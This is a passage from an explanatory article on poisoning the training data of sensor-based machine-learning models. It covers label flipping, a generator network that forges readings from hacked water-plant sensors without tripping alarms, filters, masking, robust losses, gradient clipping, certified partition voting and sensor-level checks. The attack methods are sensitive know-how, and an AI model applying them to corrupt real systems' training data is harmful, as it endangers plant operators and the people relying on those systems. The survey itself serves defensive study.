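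With three labelled examples of each activity, all three models detected and corrected every false label. The summary of results lists perfect scores for GPT-4 and Gemini with one example of each activity, but the detailed list of answers shows that both mistook one instance of climbing stairs for walking.

None of this shows how often the models would reject a correct label, which matters a great deal when false labels are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recordings have false labels, and that a model rejects all 100 but also rejects 10 per cent of the correct labels. It would then reject 1,090 labels, of which 990 are correct. Because the method replaces the labels it rejects, some of those mistakes would add false labels to the training data.

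Mithsara and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the older method of looking up similar recordings. The older method corrected every false label in two of the three collections and took about a hundredth of a second, while GPT-4 took between 12 and 25 seconds. In the third collection, the older method scored 63 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 100 per cent when given a few examples. The older method also needed about 41,000 labelled readings per activity, so a language model might be the better choice, despite being slower, when a developer has very little trusted data. The researchers did not train an activity classifier on the false labels, so they did not measure the damage those labels cause.

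### An attacker who controls some of the sensors

Many systems combine several devices, and an attacker may get into only one or two of them. At Osaka University, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata studied evasion in this situation in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, and warned that hacking even a few sensors can create a significant risk. Maisuria, Ohsita and Murata (2024) extended the idea to poisoning in *Demonstrating Data Poisoning Attacks on ML Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs*. Their data come from SWaT, the small water plant that Kravchik and colleagues also used, rather than from wearable devices.

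The attacker can read and change the values from the hacked sensors before they reach the model, but he cannot see the other sensors. He therefore installs a second neural network, the generator, which turns the hacked sensors' true readings into false ones. He trains the generator in advance, and the researchers assume he has "enough knowledge about the target model" to do so. He presumably also needs earlier recordings from the whole plant to work out how the model will respond.

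The target was a detector for the fifth of the plant's six treatment stages, a stage with 13 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). The detector predicted the next readings, turned its prediction errors into an anomaly score, and raised an alarm when the score exceeded 0.3. Its accuracy was only 71 per cent to begin with, and it found five of the seven attacks in the recordings.

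The generator must produce false readings that damage the detector as much as possible without setting off the alarm before they enter the training data. These aims conflict, and a weight called α sets the balance, with higher values favouring damage. When the researchers held α at 0.5 and added more false data, the poisoned detector gave lower anomaly scores. With 7,000 seconds of false data, a little under two hours, raising α lowered the scores further. But the detector flagged the false readings when α was high. Those generated with a low α went undetected but did less damage.

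The same trade-off forced the attacker in the other water-plant studies to proceed in small steps. The Osaka experiment adds the finding that the attacker can produce the false readings on the spot, from the hacked sensors alone. The evidence is still thin, since it covers one weak detector at one stage of one plant and an attacker who knows the model well.

Maisuria (2024), in *Countermeasures against Data Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs*, proposed a way to find hacked sensors. Several copies of the training process run side by side, each without the readings from certain sensors. If the updates computed with one group of sensors keep differing from the rest, that group's suspicion score rises until it crosses a threshold. In the test, this method identified the hacked group, but training took a long time. The method also depends on the uncompromised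 sensors providing enough information without the others.

### Control of labels and control of readings

An attacker who controls only labels has to work with genuine recordings, so he cannot invent an extreme reading like the pump's 520 degrees. He can also change each label only once, so the number of trucks limits any attack that relabels trucks. But he needs little skill. Dahme's attack requires no knowledge of the model. Shahid and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training algorithm and the type of model, but the single random draw they tested does not use that knowledge.

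An attacker who controls the readings has more freedom but usually needs more preparation. eCampusOntario similarly writes in an open textbook that an attacker who changes features as well as labels has more flexibility but typically needs in-depth knowledge of the model and its training data. The Osaka attacker fits this description, except that he does not set the labels. He has to rely on the plant to accept his false readings as normal, and the sensors he does not control may reveal the attack.

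A volunteer with a wearable device controls both the device and the labels on its data. Someone who leaves a phone on a table and reports a run gives the developer a false training example without hacking anything. Digital signatures on the stored data, which Dahme recommends, would expose a label that somebody changed later, but not one that was false when the volunteer entered it.

The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. Relabelling a recording of a truck does not alter the sound, so an auditor can play the clip and correct the label. A hacked sensor replaces the true reading before it is stored, so an auditor cannot recover it and can only compare the false reading with what other sensors recorded at the same moment.

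## Defences: removing suspicious points and limiting the effect of each one

An auditor cannot recheck every reading by hand, so operators usually use software to search for false ones. A filter scores each training point by how unusual it looks and deletes the most unusual ones before training starts. Filters work well against crude attacks, but an attacker who takes the filter into account can often get past it, so researchers have also looked for training methods that tolerate undetected false points.

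### How filters score a point

The simplest filter computes the centre μ of each class and deletes any point that lies further than a set radius r from the centre of its own class:

‖x − μ‖ > r

Steinhardt and colleagues call this the sphere defence. It is weak when there are many features. If 784 features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical genuine point lies about 28 units from the centre, so the radius must be at least that large. A false point can then lie 28 standard deviations from the centre in a single direction without being removed. The researchers therefore combine the sphere with a "slab", which measures distance only along the line between the two class centres.

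A nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from each point to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour and deletes the points with the largest distances. This also works for classes that do not form a single round cluster. A loss filter trains a classifier on all the data, deletes the points with the highest loss, and trains again.

The pump's false reading of 520 degrees, labelled "fault", lies seven standard deviations from the mean of the 50 fault readings and hundreds of degrees from its nearest neighbour, so the first two filters easily find it. A loss filter based on squared error would miss it and delete genuine faults first, because after training the false reading has a loss of 0.94, while a genuine fault at 30 degrees has a loss of 0.98.

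Another defence, RONI (reject on negative impact), trains the classifier with and without each point and rejects points that lower accuracy. This requires a lot of retraining. It also assumes that false points lower overall accuracy, which targeted attacks are designed to avoid. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) notes that targeted attacks have defeated RONI.

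### Why the most damaging point often looks strange

Paudice and colleagues argue that the strongest attacks are easy to spot because their designers considered the learning algorithm but not the checks that come before it. Against a linear classifier, such an attack pushes a false point to the edge of the permitted range, as in the two-dimensional test of the 2012 attack on SVMs. In a similar test by Paudice and colleagues, the point again ended up at the edge, well away from the genuine points of its class.

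One defence needs a small set of trusted data. The operator uses it to learn how far genuine points of each class usually lie from their neighbours, then sets a cut-off distance for each class so that, for example, 99 per cent of trusted points would pass. The filter deletes any new point that lies farther from its neighbours than the cut-off for its class.

A fast nearest-neighbour filter undid most of the damage from poisoning in tests on spam and on handwritten 1s and 7s. Adding 160 optimised false images to the digit classifier's 800 training images raised its error rate from 3.7 to 39.1 per cent, and the filter brought it down to 7 per cent. For spam, adding 40 false emails to 200 genuine ones raised the error rate from 11.2 to 19.5 per cent, and the filter brought it back to 11.6 per cent. When there was no attack, filtering barely raised the error rate.

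These are good results, but the trusted sets were as large as the training sets. A classifier trained on 800 clean digits gets 3.7 per cent wrong, so a defender with 800 trusted images would have done better to train on those alone. The filter makes more sense when trusted data are too scarce to train on, but the experiments did not test how small the trusted set could be.

The filter worked less well against random label flips, because a flipped point keeps its genuine features. With 20 per cent false labels in the spam data, it reduced the error rate only from 18.0 to 14.9 per cent. With the filter in place, random flips did more harm than the optimised attack.

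### Poison that passes the filters

An attacker can design false points to pass the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang searched for harmful points only among those that a filter would accept. They also placed the false points close together so that none looked isolated. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent, despite defences based on class centres, nearest neighbours and loss.

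The attacker in that experiment knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. No real attacker would know exactly which messages the classifier will later receive. Without the test set, the best attack still reached an error rate of about 19 per cent, so most of the damage did not depend on knowing it. But the attacker does need to know the clean data and the training procedure to predict what the filter will accept and how the classifier will respond.

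Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also note that a defender with plenty of trusted data can solve the problem by training on it alone, but collecting that much may be expensive or impossible. A defence built on a small trusted set gives the attacker a new target, because a few false points in that set can compromise the whole filter.

### Why a filter fitted to poisoned data can be misled

Most operators have no trusted set, so they compute class centres and typical distances from the data they want to clean. Suppose six readings of 520 degrees, all labelled "fault", join the pump's 49 genuine faults. They raise the class mean to 83 degrees and increase the standard deviation so much that each false reading is only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. A filter that deletes points beyond three standard deviations keeps all six, although it would have deleted a single such reading. A filter based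 on the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour also keeps them, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. The threshold between "safe" and "fault" rises to 52 degrees, so the classifier misses every genuine fault.

Statisticians call this masking. Using medians prevents it in the pump's case. The median of the 55 readings is still close to 30 degrees, and the median distance from that value is still close to what it usually is, so all six false readings stand out again.

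Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect with more features. They first gave the defender the true class centres, which nobody would know in practice. None of the attacks they tried then raised the error rate above 4 per cent on 1s and 7s or on photographs of dogs and fish, even with false points equal to 30 per cent of the clean data. When the defender had to compute the centres from the poisoned data, the error rate reached 40 per cent for the digits and 22 per cent for the photographs. The false points had moved one centre sideways, which rotated the slab so that it included a region the original filter would have excluded. Both image sets remained safe with 5 per cent false points or fewer.

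Filtering with the true centres does not always stop an attack. In the same study, an attack on a classifier of film reviews got past the filter that used them and nearly doubled the error rate. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker can use each irrelevant word to move a point in another direction without making it look unusual along the line between the classes.

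### Current defences for regression

Defences have not clearly overtaken attacks since then, at least for models that predict a number. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attacker chooses false points to maximise

α · (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection)

With α = 1, the attacker chooses points only for the damage they do. With lower values, the attacker prefers points roughly one standard deviation from the clean model's prediction, where genuine points are common. Each of these points does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. The researchers consider an attack with many points realistic for sensors. Plants often buy many devices from the same few suppliers, so an attacker who can exploit a flaw in one device may be able to exploit it in hundreds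 with little extra effort.

One study tested the attack on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The defences included TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the lowest loss, and SEVER, which deletes points whose gradients stand out. Against stealthy attacks, these defences often left the model less accurate than it would have been without them. When there are many false points, the model fits them, the genuine points begin to look like outliers, and the filter deletes the genuine points instead. Some defences failed in this way even against attackers who made no effort to hide, once the poisoning fraction exceeded about 15 per cent.

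TRIM also requires the user to specify how many points to delete. In one artificial example, the researchers gave it the exact number, and it still missed some false points once they made up about 24 per cent of the data. Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need this number. It fits a model that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction, and deletes points outside the margin. Contradictory data widen the margin, so BayesClean deletes fewer genuine points as the attack grows. It did better than most of the other defences when false points exceeded 20 to 30 per cent of the data, and about as well for smaller attacks.

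The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence was in use, so the attacks could have been even stronger. But many of the failures involved far more false data than the attacks on classifiers described earlier, so the study does not show that a few stealthy points would do much damage.

### Loss functions that limit a point's pull

Instead of finding false points, a defender can make sure that no single point matters much. A cap on the sensor's range does this directly, as the pump example showed. Another option is to change the loss. The Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics, treats small and large errors differently. For a point that misses its target by e, it charges

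- e²/2, if |e| is at most δ
- δ|e| − δ²/2, if |e| is larger.

For errors larger than δ, the Huber loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so the error's contribution to the gradient never exceeds δ. But in a linear model, this contribution is multiplied by the feature value to give the effect on the slope. A reading 495 degrees from the midpoint can still affect the slope 99 times as much as one 5 degrees away. The Huber loss therefore protects well against extreme labels but offers little protection against extreme features. In the 2026 regression study, it performed poorly on three of the four data sets.

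Capping the loss itself is a stronger defence. One reading of 520 labelled "safe" ruined the pump's SVM because its loss exceeded the combined loss of all the genuine faults. If each point's loss is capped at 2, the false reading adds at most 2 to the total, and the old rule still has a much lower total loss than the ruined one. An attacker would need about as many false readings as there are genuine faults to overturn it, much as with a median.

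However, capping the loss makes it non-convex, so training can settle on a rule that is better than similar rules but far from the best. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker might steer training towards such a rule.

### Limits on each point's gradient

Neural networks learn in many small steps, and at each step every training point in the current batch contributes a gradient g. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit C and keeps its direction:

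g becomes g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

With C = 5, the false reading of 520 labelled "safe" affects the pump's SVM only about as much as one ordinary mislabelled reading.

Hong and colleagues tested clipping combined with small amounts of random noise, a method developers normally use to protect the privacy of training data. They first compared gradients in tests with pictures of clothing, and found that those of false points were longer than those of clean points and often pointed in nearly the opposite direction. The difference was greatest when they retrained an existing model, because it already fitted the clean points. But when the false points carried a white square as a trigger, the difference faded as the network learned to recognise the square, so clipping can slow down a backdoor but may not prevent it.

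The researchers then trained a classifier to tell dresses from coats and added false points equal to 40 per cent of the clean data. Random label flips reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 2.8 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent when gradients were clipped at C = 4. Adding noise gave no further benefit. Clipping did not help against the much stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 17.8 per cent and the clipped classifier's by 21.7 per cent with C = 2. This is probably because clipping limits the length of each gradient but not their sum, so thousands of false points whose gradients point the same way can still add up to a large change.

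Clipping did better against the targeted attack with a single false image, which it prevented. Attackers who could add several images needed more of them to succeed. These results are expected from a limit on the effect of each point, and they suggest that clipping is suited to defending against attacks that rely on very few points.

### Bounds on the damage from any attack

These experiments don't rule out a cleverer attack. A certified defence has a proven bound on the damage from any attack of a given size. Steinhardt and colleagues derived such a bound for classifiers that first filter their data and then minimise a convex loss.

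The argument starts with any fixed classifier g. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the trained classifier's total cannot be higher than that of g. The total for g consists of its loss on the genuine points and its loss on the false ones, and no false point can cost more than the worst point that the filter would accept. If there are ε false points for every genuine one, the average loss of the trained classifier on genuine training points is therefore at most

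(average loss of g on genuine points) + ε · (largest loss of g on any permitted point)

If g is the old rule for the pump, f(x) = (x − 25)/5, the average hinge loss on the genuine readings is about 0.16. If the filter accepts readings from 0 to 50 degrees, the worst permitted point is 50 degrees with the label "safe", which has a hinge loss of 6. With one false reading for 98 genuine ones, the bound is 0.16 + 6/98, or about 0.22. Every misclassified reading has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most about 22 per cent of the genuine readings wrong. A steeper g lowers this limit to about 15 per cent. If the filter accepts readings of 520 degrees, the bound exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee.

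The pump's bound is loose, because one reading of 50 degrees does far less damage than the bound allows. With true class centres and 30 per cent of false data, the certified limits on the error rate were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the dogs and fish, while the strongest attack caused 4 per cent.

These limits assume that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the filter does not delete genuine points that matter. Calculating them also requires the clean data, which an operator under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

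### Voting among models trained on separate data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that gives a guarantee for each prediction without assuming anything about what the false points look like. The defender splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has them vote. An added point falls in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

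Suppose 50 models classify a reading, and 35 vote "fault" and 15 vote "safe". In the worst case, each false point turns one vote from "fault" to "safe". Nine false points make the result 26 to 24, so the answer is still "fault". A tenth would produce a tie. In general, the answer cannot change if the number of added or deleted points is at most half the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead is first reduced by one.

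Altering a point counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one point and adding another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands four altered points.

The proof requires a fixed formula that assigns each point to a part based on that point alone. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. If the assignment depended on the order or number of points, adding one point could move many genuine points and change many models. Training on the same data must also always produce the same model.

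*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors. If the clean models classify an input carrying the trigger correctly and by a large enough margin, a few poisoned training points cannot change the prediction. Voting does not address a trigger that already fools clean models, which is a form of evasion.

### The cost in accuracy

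Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it makes more mistakes. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The third column shows how many added or deleted points the vote withstands for at least half of the test images, counting only images that it classifies correctly.

| Data | Models | Points withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
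| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| German road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| German road signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

The digits are easy enough that 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, still reach the right answer by vote, because their mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits. The photographs are harder to classify. A single network trained on all 50,000 can classify more than 90 per cent correctly, so even the 50-model version is over 20 percentage points less accurate. Using more models lowers accuracy further, because the extra votes are mostly wrong.

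Nine points out of 50,000 is a poisoning fraction of 0.018 per cent. The guarantee covers an attacker who adds one or a few points, but not the benchmark attacks on the same photographs, which added 500 false images when the classifier was trained from random weights.

It may be impossible to do much better than voting without models that learn from less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate at most a number of false points proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true and the individual models use data as efficiently as possible, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

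Guarantees are much stronger against attacks that change only labels, because the features remain trustworthy. Every model can then use features learned from all the images, and only the labels are split among the models. With this method, 1,000 models classified 89 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the results for at least half of the photographs were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not cover sensor spoofing, which changes the features.

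### The strongest guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Under ordinary voting, the worst-case assumption is that one false point is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They calculated how many labels an attacker would have to change in each part of the training data to switch the vote of the model trained on it, and then found the combination of switched votes that would overturn the result with the fewest label changes.

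Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and a tie would go to the current answer. An attacker has to switch four votes to change the result, so the ordinary guarantee covers three changed labels. If switching each vote takes at least 20 changed labels, the new guarantee covers 79. The new calculation therefore allows fewer models, each trained on more data. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten models with the new calculation withstood up to 26.5 per cent more label changes than 1,000 models with the old one.

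The method covers only attacks that change labels, and its main results are for infinitely wide networks, which are a mathematical idealisation. For attackers who can also change features, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting among separately trained models as the best certified defence.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses gradient clipping to certify a single model. If no gradient can be longer than C, n added points can change the sum of the gradients at any step by at most nC. The method tracks every set of weights that training could reach under this limit, and certifies a prediction if all of them produce it. But the range of possible weights widens with each step, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that bounds of this type can become useless after a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes.

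*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids such loose estimates by encoding the whole training process as one large optimisation problem. The method works with standard, unmodified training and determines exactly whether any attack of a given type can succeed. It will probably be hard to scale, because problems of this kind can take exponentially long to solve. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind for label poisoning was practical only with a few hundred training points.

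### Counting sensors instead of readings

Most of these guarantees hold only up to a certain number of poisoned training points, and a single sensor can produce many. A compromised thermometer that reports once a minute produces 1,440 false readings a day. If a formula divides the training data into 50 parts, and each part trains a separate model, that thermometer can affect all 50 models on the first day.

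The operator could instead put all the data from one sensor into the same part. The proof holds for any rule that confines each attack to a limited number of parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), for example, extends voting to networks of linked items by assigning each label or link to exactly one part. If the operator grouped data by sensor, each malicious sensor could affect only one part, however much false data it sent. A vote of 35 to 15 would therefore withstand nine such sensors, whether they were newly added or existing ones that had been compromised.

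This defence suits a city with hundreds of similar microphones or a company with thousands of wearable devices, but not the water plant, where the detector cannot learn from each sensor alone because it has to compare them. It also fails if an attacker can make one device pose as many, so the operator has to know where each reading came from.

### Challenge-response sensing

Some sensors, such as radar, lidar and magnetic wheel-speed sensors, emit a signal and measure what comes back. *PyCRA* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2015) detects spoofing of these sensors by switching off the emitted signal for brief, randomly chosen moments. A genuine echo disappears at once, so anything the sensor still measures must come from another source.

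The attacker cannot predict the pauses, and needs some time to notice one and stop transmitting. That delay reveals the attack only if the sensor can measure it. In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues showed that an attacker can react in time to escape detection by sampling faster than the sensor does.

The check does not work for thermometers, microphones, cognitive radio receivers or the pump's accelerometer, because they emit nothing that could be switched off. Trippel and colleagues suggested sampling the accelerometer's output at slightly random moments instead, so that a tone no longer produces a steady false signal. This does not remove the constant offset that an overloaded amplifier adds before sampling.

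An attacker who has taken over the sensor's software can report that the sensor passed every challenge. Real objects also pass the test. The metal reflectors used in the radar backdoor experiment, for example, return a genuine echo that stops when the radar stops.

### Comparison between sensors

A false reading often conflicts with what other sensors measure. If flow meters show that a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres is gaining 2 cubic metres of water an hour, its level should rise by 20 centimetres an hour. If the level sensor reports no change, either it or a flow meter is wrong. For the pump, an engineer could fit a second accelerometer with a different resonant frequency, since a tone that shakes the mass in one would hardly affect the other.

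No two sensors agree perfectly, so the check has to allow for some difference, and an attacker can keep false readings within that allowance. If the check allows a discrepancy of 1 centimetre an hour, a false level can drift by 24 centimetres in a day. Comparing the sensors over a longer period would reveal the drift, unless the flow meters' errors build up as quickly. The gradual attacks on the water plant exploited the same kind of tolerance, which retraining then increased.

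Comparing sensors also fails if the attacker controls enough of them to make them agree, or if they share a weakness. For example, two accelerometers of the same model respond to the same tone, as Trippel and colleagues' paired specimens did.

### Signed records

A sensor can attach a digital signature to each reading, computed from the reading and a secret key. Editing the reading later invalidates the signature. If each record also includes a hash of the previous one, deleting or reordering records is also detectable. Technicians can sign labels in the same way.

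A signature proves where a record came from, but the record can still be false. A thermometer with a heater beside it signs the wrong temperature, and an attacker who has stolen the key can sign anything. Signed records are still useful after such an attack. If the operator discovers that one device was compromised in March, they can delete everything it has sent since then and retrain. Signatures also make voting by sensor workable, provided that the operator controls who gets a key.

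The table shows what each check can do about five ways of getting false or misleading data into a training set.

| Source of the data | Challenge-response | Comparison between sensors | Signed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signal sent to a radar or lidar sensor | Detects it unless the attacker reacts fast enough | Detects a clear conflict | Miss it |
| Sound or heat applied to a passive sensor | Not available | Detects a clear conflict | Miss it |
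| Compromised device | Misses it | Detects a clear conflict | Miss it if the device holds the key |
| Stored readings or labels edited later | Misses it | May detect edited readings, but not labels | Detect it |
| Real event staged on purpose | Misses it | Misses it if the sensors all measure the event | Miss it |

The attack in the last row is the hardest to defend against. When someone shakes the pump by hand, the vibration is real, every accelerometer on the housing measures it accurately, the signatures are valid, and a technician who inspects the pump correctly labels the readings "normal". The readings are misleading only because pumps in ordinary use don't vibrate like this. Voting could still limit the damage if the operator put all the readings from one day into the same part of the training data, because an attacker who shook the pump for a single afternoon would then affect only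 one model.
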